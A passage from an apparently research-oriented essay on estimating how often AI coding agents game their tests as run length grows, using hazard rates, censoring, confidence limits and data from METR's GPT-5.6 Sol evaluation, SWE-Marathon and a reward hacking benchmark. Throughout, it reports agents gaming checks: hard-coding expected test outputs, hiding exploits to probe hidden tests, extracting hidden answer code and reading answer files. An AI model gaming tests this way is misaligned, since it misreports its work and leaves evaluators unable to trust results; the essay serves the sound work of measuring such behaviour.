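where D is the number of runs with an event and E is the total exposure. (He writes T for the total.) A gamed run counts towards E only up to its first event, and a clean run counts in full. Statisticians call a clean run censored, because all they know is that its first event, if there would ever have been one, lies beyond the point where observation stopped. The method also requires that the reason a run stopped carries no information about whether gaming was about to follow.

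A common shortcut divides the number of gamed runs by the total length of all runs, but this substantially underestimates the hazard when rates are high. At a hazard of 0.19 per hour, agents would game about 78 of 100 eight-hour runs. Of the 800 total hours, only about 411 come before the first event in each run. Dividing 78 by 411 gives the correct hazard of 0.19, while dividing by 800 gives 0.10. The error is small for the hypothetical agent that gamed ten of 100 five-hour runs, where the shortcut gives 0.020 per hour and the formula for h gives 0.021.

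Event times also make it possible to estimate a hazard that changes during a run. Suppose that in 100 eight-hour runs, agents game 20 in the first hour, on average half an hour in, and ten more during the remaining seven hours, on average midway through that period. The first hour contributes 90 hours of exposure, so its hazard is 20/90, or 0.22 per hour. The later hours contribute 525 hours, so their hazard is 10/525, or 0.019 per hour. Pooling everything gives 30/615, or 0.049 per hour, which is too low for the first hour and too high for the rest.

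Projecting these rates means adding up the risk over the run, a sum Rodríguez calls the cumulative hazard. If the sum is H, the chance of at least one event is 1 − e^(−H). For 40 hours, H is 0.22 for the first hour plus 39 × 0.019 for the rest, or 0.97, which gives a 62% chance of gaming. The pooled rate would give 86%. The 62% figure still assumes that the hazard does not change after the eighth hour.

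Epidemiologists do the same with many periods and groups at once. *Methods for stratification of person-time and events* splits people's time at risk by age, sex and calendar year, then fits a Poisson regression, a model for counts that accounts for the time at risk in each cell. Splitting agent hours by model, task and hour of the run would work the same way.

For short runs, an analyst can estimate a hazard at each step. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) does this for a different event, an agent making a claim that ends its episode. It treats agents that never make a claim as censored at the 20-step limit and fits a logistic regression with a separate baseline for each step, so the hazard can rise or fall.

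### A regression that tests for proportionality

Most evaluators publish no event times. With runs of several lengths and a yes or no for each, they can still test whether gaming is proportional to length. Under a constant hazard, −ln(1 − p) = hL. Taking logarithms again gives

ln(−ln(1 − p)) = ln h + ln L.

The left-hand side is called the complementary log-log of p. A complementary log-log regression puts a coefficient b in front of ln L and estimates it from the data:

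ln(−ln(1 − p)) = a + b ln L.

It can also include terms for the model, the scaffold or the task. A coefficient of 1 means that the cumulative hazard is proportional to length, as it would be under a constant hazard. Doubling the run then doubles the cumulative hazard, and h is e^a. With any other coefficient, no single hourly rate applies to all lengths, and the projection becomes

P = 1 − (1 − p)^((L/T)^b).

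The choice of b can matter more than the starting rate, as the 2% example shows.

| Coefficient b | Growth in cumulative hazard when a run is ten times as long | Projection from 2% at 50 steps to 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 2% |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 6% |
| 1 | 10 times | 18% |
| 1.5 | 32 times | 47% |

Rodríguez shows that this form of regression follows from a continuous-time hazard when the observer sees only whether an event occurred within an interval. He adds that analysts more often use logistic regression, probably because they know it better. The two nearly agree when gaming is rare but differ at high rates, because a coefficient of 1 in a logistic regression means that doubling the length doubles the odds. An agent that games half of its one-hour runs would then game 67% of its two-hour runs, whereas a constant hazard implies 75%.

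Software for the test comes from stem cell research, where scientists put different numbers of cells into cultures and count the cultures that grow. R Documentation's *Extreme Limiting Dilution Analysis* describes a function that first fixes the coefficient at 1 to estimate the frequency of stem cells, then tests whether the data fit that value. A worked example in WEHI's *ELDA*, the web version of the tool, uses 24 cultures at each of five doses from 50 to 800 cells. Between 2 and 21 cultures grew at each dose. The estimated coefficient is 1.05, which does not differ significantly from 1 (p = 0.80). The estimated frequency of one stem cell in 403 predicts growth in about 3 cultures at the lowest dose and 21 at the highest.

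WEHI's other example, with doses from 500 to 30,000 cells, gives a coefficient of 0.293 and a clear rejection of proportionality. At that coefficient, a sixtyfold increase in dose raises the cumulative hazard only a little more than threefold. The evaluation in which agents gamed 30% of the 0.1-hour runs and 50% of the 8-hour runs is even further from proportionality, with a coefficient of 0.15.

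According to R Documentation, a coefficient above 1 suggests that a positive result needs two or more cells acting together. The counterpart in a coding task might be an exploit that needs several discoveries, such as where the scorer keeps its files and when it restores them. *LDAcoop*, a newer tool for cell cultures, models cooperation and competition between cells instead of assuming proportionality.

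Coefficients below 1 are harder to interpret because they can result from either a hazard that falls during a run or a mixture of tasks with different hazards. In the set where half the tasks cannot be gamed and half have a hazard of 0.5 per hour, agents game 20% of one-hour runs and 49% of eight-hour runs. The coefficient between those two points is 0.54, although the hazard is constant within every task.

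*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Ruiqi Zhao, 2026) shows the same effect for agents' failures. Zhao simulated tasks that each had a constant hazard but differed in difficulty, then fitted a single curve to the pooled results. The curve's shape parameter, which is equivalent to b, was 0.53. So a pooled coefficient below 1 is not evidence that agents become less likely to game as they work. Separating the explanations requires running the same tasks at several lengths. Zhao proposes cutting each task off at different points and repeating the runs.

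### How precise the converted rate is

The precision of a converted rate depends on the number of events observed. When the evaluator knows the event times, Rodríguez gives the standard error of the hazard as √D/E. For D = 78 events in E = 411 hours, the standard error is 0.021 per hour, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 0.15 to 0.23 per hour. The formula assumes a large sample and is unreliable for a handful of events.

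For small counts, an exact interval on the share of gamed runs is safer. Its lower limit is the rate at which a count at least as high as the one observed would have a 2.5% chance of occurring, and its upper limit is the rate at which a count at least as low would. Converting each limit with the formula for h gives an interval for the hazard.

The hypothetical agent that gamed two of 100 ten-minute runs has an exact interval of 0.2% to 7.0% per run, or 1.5 to 44 per hundred hours. The agent that gamed ten of 100 five-hour runs has an interval of 4.9% to 17.6% per run, or 1.0 to 3.9 per hundred hours. The estimated hourly rates differ by a factor of six, but their intervals overlap, so two gamed runs are too few to show that the first agent is worse per hour.

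Projecting a rate to longer runs magnifies the uncertainty. If the 2% for 50-step runs also came from 100 runs, the projected 18% for 500 steps has an interval of 2% to 52%. For 5,000 steps, the interval is 22% to 99.9%. These intervals account only for sampling error in the count, and they are correct only if the hazard is constant.

They also assume that all runs are independent, but runs that share a task seldom are. Zhao, Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs were unanimous, either all successes or all failures, where independence would predict about 60%. The five *SWE-Marathon* tasks with no gaming attempts suggest that gaming probably clusters in a similar way, which would make these intervals too narrow.

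One remedy is to resample tasks instead of runs. The analyst draws tasks at random, allowing repeats, keeps all the runs of each drawn task, and recalculates the hazard. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Zhao resamples families of related tasks 1,000 times, since similar tasks may share the same weaknesses. Some models in METR's older data have as few as five families, which is too few for a reliable interval.

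### When no run was gamed

If an evaluator finds no gaming, the estimated hazard and its standard error are both zero, which makes the estimate look perfectly precise. Resampling doesn't help, because every resample also contains zero events. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, warns against concluding from zero detected events that a treatment is harmless, and tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly investigators looked for harm, how many patients they followed and for how long.

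The usual upper limit on the hazard after a clean result is the value at which that result would have only a 5% chance of occurring. With a hazard of h per hour, the chance of 300 clean hours is e^(−300h), which falls to 5% when 300h is 3.0, or at a hazard of 0.01 per hour. In general, the limit is three divided by the amount of clean exposure, which is known as the rule of three. An agent with no gaming in 300 one-hour runs could therefore still have a hazard of about 1% per hour, which means a 33% chance of gaming in a 40-hour run.

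The 3 in the rule is −ln(0.05), where the 5% corresponds to 95% confidence, and it can be replaced to get a different confidence level. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends a formula for small trials that allows this choice. At 99% confidence, the numerator is 4.6, and the limits become 1.5% per hour and 46% over 40 hours. A two-sided 95% interval leaves 2.5% in the upper tail, which gives limits of 1.2% per hour and 39% over 40 hours.

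Under a constant hazard, 30 clean ten-hour runs give the same upper limit on the hourly rate as 300 clean one-hour runs. The ten-hour runs are still better evidence about a 40-hour run, because the result is extrapolated to a run 4 times as long rather than 40 times. Showing with 95% confidence that the chance of gaming a 40-hour run is below 1% would take about 12,000 clean hours, or about 300 runs of that length.

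A count of zero is even weaker evidence when several runs share a task. If the 300 clean runs came from ten tasks with 30 runs each, and the agent either always or never games a given task, the evaluator effectively has ten observations. The upper limit on the share of tasks the agent games is then 26%, and running the same ten tasks more often would not lower it.

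## How to measure the length of a run, and when it ends

The conversion formulas work in any unit of length, but the choice of unit can change a comparison between two agents more than tenfold. Four of the six candidate units measure the run: steps, output tokens (the text the model writes), total tokens (the text it reads and writes) and elapsed hours. The other two, human task length and code size, measure the task, so they are the same for every agent that attempts it.

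| Unit | What it tracks | What else changes it | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | Actions the agent takes | Repeated actions, and how much the scaffold packs into one action | When in a run does gaming start? |
| Output tokens | Text the model writes | How wordy the model is | How readily do models game for the work they do? |
| Total tokens | Mostly text the model rereads | How the scaffold manages context | How much gaming comes with a given computing bill? |
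| Agent clock time | Time the agent is running | Server speed, and waiting for programs to finish | How many cases a day will a monitoring team face? |
| Human task length | Size and difficulty of the task | Who did the timing or estimating | How much gaming should one expect on a longer project? |
| Code size | Size of the program the task calls for | Programming language and style | The same, for building software from scratch |

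### Steps and hours

An agent's log is a list of steps, so an evaluator can find the step at which gaming began, which is the event time needed to divide events by exposure. The case studies in *SWE-Marathon* do this for three runs. On the Kubernetes task, Gemini 3.1 Pro decided after about 25 steps that the honest work was infeasible and began planning a bypass. GPT-5.5 worked on the C compiler until about step 513, then started writing out the results that the visible tests expected. Gemini 3.5 Flash was at step 1,505 of a WebAssembly task when it planned a validator that would recognize the test files it was supposed to reject. The benchmark's developers picked these runs as illustrations, so the runs don't show when gaming typically starts.

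One step can involve much more work than another. In one run under Terminus 2, the open-source scaffold that *SWE-Marathon* uses to compare seven models, the agent made the same tool call 877 times in a row. Under Terminus 2, 32% of tool calls repeat an earlier call from the same run, compared with 4% under Anthropic's Claude Code. If repeated calls carried no risk of gaming, leaving them out of the step count would raise the rate per step by 47% under Terminus 2 and by 4% under Claude Code.

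That correction would probably be too large. An agent repeats a call when it reruns the tests after editing its program, and a failed test may be what leads it to cheat. *SWE-Marathon* classifies only 6% to 18% of each scaffold's tool budget as strict waste, such as rereading the same file or making an edit that changes nothing.

Publishers may also mean different things by a step. *SWE-Marathon* lists medians of 2,347 steps for its tasks and 7.6 million tokens per run, or roughly 3,200 tokens per step. That is very few if a step is one call to the model, because the scaffold resends its instructions, tool definitions and earlier output with every call. The benchmark may count something smaller as a step, or the two medians may come from different sets of runs. A reader shouldn't combine its step count with a rate per tool call from another source.

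Hours are easier to define. They suit a company that monitors deployed agents, because it knows how many agents it runs and for how long. The company can't work out how many cases to expect in a day from a rate per task alone. For example, Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did something a reasonable user would strongly object to in 0.251% of real coding tasks from OpenAI's staff. This figure covers more than reward hacking, but the arithmetic is the same. If the tasks took ten minutes each, the rate would be 1.5 cases per hundred hours, and a company running agents for 1,000 hours a day would have about 15 cases daily. If they took two hours each, it would have one or two.

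Clock time has a weakness as a measure because it includes waiting. One task in *SWE-Marathon* gives the agent ten hours to improve a small language model through a remote training service. While the service trains, the agent may have nothing to do and no chance to reward-hack. A slow server also adds waiting, so the same agent can have a lower hourly rate of reward hacking when the server is busy.

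### Why total tokens mislead

The runs in *SWE-Marathon* consumed 36.3 billion input tokens and produced 192.7 million output tokens, so output was about 0.5% of the total. Most of the input was context that the scaffold resent with each call. The 179 runs with an attempt at gaming amount to about five per billion total tokens, or about one per million output tokens.

Rereading also makes total tokens grow faster than the work. Suppose each step adds 1,000 tokens to the context and the scaffold sends the whole context every time. The model reads 1,000 tokens at the first step, 2,000 at the second and so on, which comes to

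1,000 × n(n + 1)/2

tokens after n steps. That is about 5 million tokens for 100 steps and 20 million for 200. Doubling the work quadruples the tokens, until the context is full and the scaffold has to shorten it.

This can produce a false result in a test for proportionality. If the hazard per step is constant, doubling the steps doubles the cumulative hazard but quadruples the total tokens, so a regression on total tokens would give a coefficient of about 0.5 instead of 1. The agent would appear to game less readily as it works, even though its behaviour at each step had not changed.

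Token use is also very uneven across runs. In *SWE-Marathon* the median run used 7.6 million tokens, the mean was 27.2 million, and the largest run used 877.4 million, about 115 times the median. With 13.8% of runs gamed, putting the median into the conversion formula gives 20 attempts per billion tokens, while dividing the 179 gamed runs by the total tokens used in all runs gives five. The second method is right if the hazard per token is constant, because exposure is the total over all runs. Long runs contribute most of that total, and it can't be calculated from the median. The second estimate is still slightly too low because it includes tokens that agents used after they had begun to game.

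### One model under two scaffolds

GPT-5.5 used a median of 0.40 million tokens per run under Terminus 2 and 4.8 million under Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. Claude Opus 4.7 used 4.4 million under Terminus 2 and 21.9 million under Claude Code. *SWE-Marathon* therefore recommends reporting token use for each pairing of model and scaffold.

It reports only a combined gaming figure for the two scaffolds, 57 attempts by GPT-5.5 in 200 runs. If the model gamed 28.5% of its runs under each, the formula would give 0.84 attempts per million tokens under Terminus 2 and 0.07 under Codex, a twelvefold difference even though the model gamed equally often under both.

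The analysis of failed runs does separate the scaffolds. Gaming accounts for 57% of GPT-5.5's classified failures under Terminus 2 (24 of 42) and 24% under Codex. Converting these shares with the same median token counts gives rates of 2.1 and 0.06 per million tokens, a 37-fold difference. Neither rate is a usable estimate, because the medians cover all runs, while the shares cover only failures on half of the tasks. Most of the 37-fold difference comes from the twelvefold difference in tokens. The rest comes from the shares, which differ by a factor of 2.4, or about three after the logarithm in the formula.

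Counting output tokens would reduce this problem, since a scaffold can't inflate that count by resending old text. But the count still depends on how verbose the model is. One model may write a page of reasoning before each command while another writes a line.

### Gaming changes the length of the run

Agents often skip the assigned work when they game their tests, which may be why runs with an attempted exploit in *SWE-Marathon* used only 5% to 45% as many tokens as runs without one.

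Gaming can shorten a run, which makes run length a misleading predictor of gaming. Suppose every honest run at a task takes 10 million tokens and gaming cuts that to 2 million. All the gaming will then be among the short runs, and an evaluator who sorts runs by length may wrongly conclude that long runs are safer. The shortening causes no problem when the evaluator divides events by exposure, because a gamed run's exposure ends at its first event anyway.

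Gaming itself may account for only part of the saving in *SWE-Marathon*. *SWE-Marathon* compares gamed and honest runs at the same task but does not specify whether they also share a model and scaffold. GPT-5.5 under Terminus 2 uses very few tokens and has the highest share of gaming among its failures, so it could lower the average for gamed runs even if gaming saved nothing. Frequent gaming could also explain part of its low median. Comparing gamed and honest runs within each pairing of model and scaffold would help separate these effects.

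Success can also shorten a run. On a task to translate a robotics program from one machine-learning library to another, passing runs used a median of 2.2 million tokens and failing runs 9.0 million. But on the protein-network task the medians were nearly equal, at 18.5 and 19.5 million. A capable agent can therefore have a high reward-hacking rate per token just because it finishes its honest work quickly.

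A regression of gaming on length should use a length that the evaluator fixes before the run starts, such as human task length or the time limit. The median length of honest runs on the same task is a reasonable substitute if there are enough of them, though it comes only from agents that did not cheat.

### Human task length and code size

Human task length, the time a person would need to do the task, is the natural unit for projecting to longer projects because managers already plan in it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports success rates by human task length. Between March and October, the estimated share of research tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks needing two to four hours of human work, and from 13% to 35% for those needing four to eight hours.

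In the same figures, success also varied with the kind of work, which human hours don't capture. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code for model-serving systems. Gaming rates may vary across kinds of work at least as much as success rates do, so a rate per human hour from one kind of task may be a poor guide to another.

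Converting human hours into agent hours is unreliable. *SWE-Marathon* gives agents 2 to 10 hours per task and estimates that an expert would need 40 to 400. If the shortest limit goes with the smallest estimate and the longest with the largest, each hour of the limit corresponds to 20 to 40 expert hours, and a rate per agent hour would be 20 to 40 times the rate per human hour for the same runs. But these ratios don't show how fast agents complete such work, because many runs stop well before the limit and every configuration failed more than 70% of its runs.

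METR treats its average human times as exact, although they are uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the time horizons without that assumption. Allowing for the uncertainty widened the confidence intervals by 14%. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people moved them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

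If people need 2.3 times as long as METR's figures, the true rate of gaming per human hour is 2.3 times lower than the rate calculated from those figures. This error doesn't affect a comparison between two models on the same tasks, because it changes both rates by the same factor.

A projection may not be reliable, because ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR used more skilled people to time the harder tasks. If METR did, the recorded times for long tasks are too short relative to those for short tasks. The same rise in gaming would then seem to occur over a narrower range of lengths, and the regression coefficient would be too high.

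*SpecBench* measures length by code size, which avoids the need to time anyone. An evaluator can take code size from the program that the agent has to reproduce. In *SWE-Marathon*, the reference program for the Kubernetes task has about 216,000 lines, 54 times as many as the roughly 4,000 in a blog program that agents must translate from Ruby to Rust, whereas the time limits differ by a factor of five at most. Code size is a poor measure of length for optimization tasks, where an agent may spend hours making a short program faster. Evaluators should measure the reference program, not the agent's submission, because a submission that only reproduces expected answers can be very short.

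Whether length is measured by the run or by the task matters most when comparing models. Suppose two models each have a hazard of 0.05% per step, but the first needs 200 steps for a task and the second needs 400. The first games 9.5% of its runs and the second 18%. A researcher studying how readily each model games at a given moment would call them equal, but a customer who wants the task done honestly should prefer the first.

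### Competing endings

A run ends when the agent submits its work, gives up or reaches the time limit. When calculating the hazard of gaming, we also treat the run as over once the agent first games the task. Statisticians call these endings competing risks because only one of them can happen first. The share of gamed runs therefore depends on how soon the other endings occur.

Suppose an agent has a constant gaming hazard g and a constant hazard f of finishing honestly. If nothing else can end the run, the share of runs in which gaming comes first is

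g / (g + f).

If two agents both have a gaming hazard of 0.02 per hour, they are equally likely to game in any given hour of work. The agent that finishes at a rate of 0.2 per hour games in 0.02/(0.02 + 0.2), or 9%, of its runs. The agent that finishes at 0.05 per hour games in 0.02/(0.02 + 0.05), or 29%, which is about three times as high.

A time limit of T hours multiplies the share by 1 − e^(−(g + f)T), the chance that the agent either games or finishes before the limit.

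| Time limit | Share gamed if the agent finishes at 0.2 per hour | Share gamed if it finishes at 0.05 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.1% | 28.6% |
| 10 hours | 8.1% | 14.4% |
| 2 hours | 3.2% | 3.7% |

With a two-hour limit, the agents' reported rates look almost the same because most runs stop before the difference in speed has much effect. Doubling the time limit can therefore raise the reported rates and widen the gap between agents, even if their behaviour doesn't change.

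Dividing events by exposure removes the effect. Without a limit, the first agent's runs last an average of 4.5 hours before it games or finishes, and the second's last 14.3 hours. Over 100 runs, the first agent has 9.1 events in 455 hours and the second has 28.6 events in 1,429 hours, so both have a rate of 0.02 events per hour.

Whether to project the hazard or the share depends on how a company uses the agents. If each agent works for 40 hours on one job after another, both have a 55% chance of gaming at least once. If each works on a single project and stops when the project is done, the chances are 9% and 29%. The conversion formula for a longer run applies only to the first case, because it assumes that the agent keeps working for the whole period.

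There is little published data on how runs end. Of the 526 classified failures in *SWE-Marathon*, 165 ran out of time, 40 ended because the agent stopped early, and 240 ended in faulty work. The other 81 involved gaming, a label that takes priority over all others. This rule suits the estimation of a hazard rate, since a run in which the agent gamed the task in the second hour and timed out in the tenth should count as gamed. Leaving out the 141 runs that crashed before the agent's first action does no harm, because they contain no exposure.

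How runs end varies by task and scaffold. On the protein-network task, 29 of 61 failures were timeouts and none involved gaming. On the Java language server, 24 of 61 were timeouts and 25 involved gaming. Some of the agents that timed out would presumably have gamed the task if they had had more time. By another count in the paper, Terminus 2 produced 63 of 83 timeouts, although it was used in only seven of the 13 configurations. Its many repeated calls may partly explain this.

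It is usually fair to treat a timeout as a clean run cut short, because the evaluator chose the limit in advance. The agents in *SWE-Marathon* didn't know their limits, so an approaching deadline could not have changed their behaviour. *FrontierSWE* tells agents how much time they have, so an agent might take a shortcut near the end. Its hazard would then depend on the time remaining as well as the time spent.

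Runs in which the agent gives up are harder to treat fairly. A stuck agent can either hand in unfinished work or game the tests, so an agent that gave up may have been about to game. Under Codex, 15% of GPT-5.5's classified failures were premature stops and 24% involved gaming. The share involving gaming is therefore 24% if the premature stops count as clean, and 39% if all of them would have turned into gaming. This range is wide, but an evaluator can calculate it without knowing why the agent stopped.

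In Anthropic's test of Claude Opus 4.5 on impossible tasks, every run ended when the model either hacked or gave up. It hacked in 55% of tasks under the ordinary prompt and 35% under the one that discouraged hacking. If the hazards of hacking and giving up were both constant, the model was 1.2 times as likely to hack as to give up at any moment under the first prompt, and about half as likely under the second. To tell whether the second prompt made the model less inclined to hack or quicker to give up, one would need to know how long the runs lasted as well as these percentages.

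### GPT-5.6 Sol and the missing long tasks

METR had to decide how to treat gamed runs when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before the model's release in June 2026. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same scaffold. In some cases, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

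METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, and the result depended almost entirely on what it did with these runs.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The reason is how METR finds a time horizon. It fits a curve to the model's results, with the chance of success falling as human task length rises, and takes the length at which the curve crosses 50%. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that this requires tasks the model can solve and harder ones it can't, so that the crossing lies between them. Claude Opus 4.6 had already solved some of METR's hardest tasks, and the interval for its time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours.

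Counting Sol's cheating runs as failures lowers the curve for long tasks, so it crosses 50% at 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes removes so many failures that the curve doesn't cross 50% until over 270 hours. That figure is mostly an extrapolation, because it is far beyond the range where METR trusts its suite.

Discarding the runs with cheating left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. A task loses all its data only if the model cheats in every run. METR normally launches six runs per task. A model with a 50% chance of cheating in each run would cheat in all six only 1.6% of the time, while one with a 90% chance would do so 53% of the time. Sol therefore probably cheated in almost every attempt at those tasks, which suggests that each had a weakness it could find reliably.

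Only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite would take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. Without several of the most informative tasks, the remaining results could fit a time horizon of two working days or of more than five working years.

Counting the cheating runs as failures also assumes that the model would have failed without cheating, and counting them as successes assumes that it would have succeeded. Discarding them assumes that it would have done about as well as in its honest runs at tasks of similar length, which is doubtful if the model cheats mainly when a task is too hard for it.

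METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It believes Sol is not far beyond other leading models, based on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores that OpenAI shared, which fits 11.3 hours better than 270 hours. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions.

The episode affects length-adjusted gaming rates in two ways. First, a model's time horizon is a bad unit of length because it already depends on how the evaluator treated gaming. If models were compared by how often they game tasks at their own horizons, to equalize difficulty, Sol's tasks could be 11 hours long or more than 270, depending on that treatment. The time a human needs for each task does not depend on it.

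Second, discarding gamed runs can hide gaming on long tasks, where a projection needs data. Suppose a suite has ten long tasks with six runs each, and an agent games every run at four of them and none at the other six. The rate on long tasks is 24 of 60 runs, or 40%. If the publisher discards the gamed runs and releases the rest, the data contain 36 clean long runs and nothing to show that four tasks are missing. A reader who applied the usual upper limit for a clean result would conclude that the agent games at most 8% of long runs. If the agent gamed short tasks less often, the release could also make a rising hazard look flat.

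The much longer tasks that METR added in November 2026 should make estimates for long tasks less fragile, provided that agents don't game them as consistently. METR's post on Sol doesn't give the model's cheating rate or break it down by task length, so outsiders can't calculate a hazard from it. For that, METR would need to publish how many runs it launched on each task, how many involved cheating, and how far each of those had got when the cheating began.

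## Whether gaming rises in proportion to length

The formula for projecting a rate to longer runs, P = 1 − (1 − p)^(L/T), assumes a constant hazard. Where agents have done both short and long tasks, a reader can test this assumption by projecting the rate on the short tasks to the longer length and comparing it with the actual rate on the long ones. The coefficient in the regression on length is below 1 if the actual rate is lower than the projection and above 1 if it is higher. Few published datasets allow this comparison, and in most of those that do, something else changes along with length.

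### Chains of up to seven steps

Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, deliberately varied task length by giving agents either a single step or a chain of steps. The benchmark has four families of tasks, each with six steps that build on one another: building a data pipeline, finding the cause of a fault in service logs, speeding up a program, and reconstructing a dataset from scattered files. In the data-pipeline family, the agent cleans raw logs, checks them against a set of rules, extracts features, trains a model, evaluates it, and tests it on corrupted data. In a chain, the grader recomputes the earlier outputs, so a forged file fails even if its format is right.

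Thaman tested 13 models, from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.5, with a 15-minute limit. Thaman used fixed rules to search each run's log for six kinds of exploit, and a hand check of 100 runs mostly agreed with the results. One task asked for certain request IDs from a 50-megabyte log. Doing this honestly takes about eight tool calls, but in one run o3 found a metadata file that contained the answers and finished in two.

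Agents gamed few chains of one or two steps. The rate rose moderately up to length four, jumped at five, and then levelled off or fell slightly. If the chance of gaming were the same at every step, the rate would rise smoothly with length. Thaman gives an average of 8.1% at length five, which corresponds to a constant chance of 1.7% per step. At that rate, agents would game 3.3% of two-step chains, 6.5% of four-step chains and 11% of seven-step chains.

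Thaman attributes the jump to the kind of step. Agents can check the first four steps of each family themselves, for instance by counting rows. The grader checks the fifth against data the agent never sees, so the agent has to submit its work without knowing whether it is right. If this explanation is correct, anyone projecting a rate to longer chains has to count the steps that the agent can't check, because the total number of steps would mislead. Suppose the hazard is 1% at each of the first four steps and 5% at the fifth. Agents would game 3.9% of four-step chains and 8.7% of five-step chains, but a projection from the four-step rate would put the five-step rate at only 4.9%.

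Other details of the benchmark fit this explanation less well. The rate levels off at length six, but it should rise again, to 13% in the example, because agents can't check the sixth step either. Thaman reports the jump at length five in all four families, even though the grader in the family about speeding up a program already uses hidden tests at the third and fourth steps. Chains of much simpler tasks, such as comparing version numbers, follow the same general trend at lower rates, although nothing in their design changes at the fifth step.

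The time limit could explain the levelling off. If the 15 minutes cover a whole chain, an agent has about two minutes per step in a seven-step chain, and one that runs out of time at the fifth step never reaches the last two. Longer chains would also put agents under more time pressure, which could raise the hazard at every step.

The sample may be too small to show a jump. Thaman puts the total at 35 chains per model across seven lengths, or five at each length, so a model's rate at any one length can only be a multiple of 20%. Thirteen models give 65 chains per length, which cannot produce an average of 8.1%, because five gamed chains would be 7.7% and six would be 9.2%. Averaging the models' separate rates gives the same values, because every model did the same number of chains. The 8.1% would fit 21 gamed chains out of 260, and the 2.3% that Thaman gives for chains of the simpler tasks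 would fit six out of 260. There would be 260 chains at each length if each model had done five per length in each of the four families, but that conflicts with the total of 35 chains per model.

If five of 65 chains contained gaming, the exact 95% interval for the rate runs from 2.5% to 17%. Two gamed chains at length four and five at length five would look like a steep increase on a graph, but a difference at least that large would arise by chance more than 40% of the time. The chains therefore neither confirm nor rule out a constant hazard.

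### Harder versions of the same steps

Each step also comes in a hard version, with two to ten times as much data, tighter limits on time and memory, and more hidden checks. Successful honest runs took a median of 12 tool calls on the standard version and 23 on the hard one. If the hazard of gaming is constant per tool call and these medians are used as the task lengths, a gaming rate of p on the standard version implies a rate of 1 − (1 − p)^(23/12) on the hard one.

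| Model | Standard | Hard, predicted | Hard, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.6% | 1.1% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 1.1% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.8% | 1.5% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 1.7% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 7.3% | 8.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 8.6% | 9.7% |
| o1 | 6.8% | 12.6% | 12.4% |
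| o3-mini | 7.1% | 13.2% | 13.8% |
| o4-mini | 8.4% | 15.5% | 15.2% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 21.4% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 24.9% | 22.3% |

The average prediction of 8.4% is close to the average observed rate of 9.2%, but the formula is less accurate for individual models than these averages suggest. It works well for models with middling gaming rates, such as o1, and its predictions are slightly too high for the two that game most. Its predictions are far too low for models that rarely game the standard version. GPT-4o's rate on the hard version is 2.4 times the prediction, and DeepSeek-V3's is 3.4 times.

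Sampling error could explain any one of these misses. Thaman gives a 95% interval of 0.1% to 2.6% for DeepSeek-V3's standard rate, and the upper end would predict 4.9% on the hard version, above the observed 3.9%. The two Claude 4.5 models have standard rates of 0% with an upper limit of 1.3%, which would predict up to 2.5% on the hard version.

Taken together, the six models with standard rates below 1% average 0.5% on the standard version and 3.0% on the hard one, where a constant hazard predicts 0.9%. The published intervals are about as wide as 275 observations per model would produce. With that many observations, sampling error in the standard rates could raise the group's prediction to about 1.8%, still well below 3.0%. Unless the hard version had very few runs, these models game more often on it than their extra tool calls would explain.

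Even for o1, the agreement doesn't show that length is the cause, because the hard version is longer and more difficult. Suppose an agent decides once, when it reads a task, whether to look for a shortcut, and is twice as likely to do so if the task looks hard. Its rate would roughly double from the standard version to the hard one, as o1's does, but it would game an easy task of 23 tool calls no more often than an easy task of 12. To separate the two causes, an evaluator would need to lengthen tasks without making them harder, such as by assigning ten log files to clean instead of five, and also test difficult tasks that take few calls.

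Thaman favors difficulty as the explanation, arguing that agents exploit a task when the exploit is simpler than the honest solution and that both versions offer the same opportunities for exploits. The second claim is doubtful because the hard version contains more decoys, which the benchmark elsewhere groups with cached answers as exploitable material. Thaman also cut the overall rate by 88% by tightening file access and grading, which shows that the environment can affect the rate without any change in length.

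### Larger programs

*SpecBench* covers a much wider range of sizes. Its 30 tasks, published in May 2026, range from a JSON parser, with about 1,500 lines of code in the reference program, to an operating-system kernel with about 110,000. For every tenfold increase in size, the gap between pass rates on visible and hidden tests grows by about 27 percentage points at the 90th percentile. This slope describes the worst runs, but in the abstract Zhao and colleagues round it up to 28 and present it as the growth of the gap in general. They report that the average gap grows too. The R-squared is 0.21, so code size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation.

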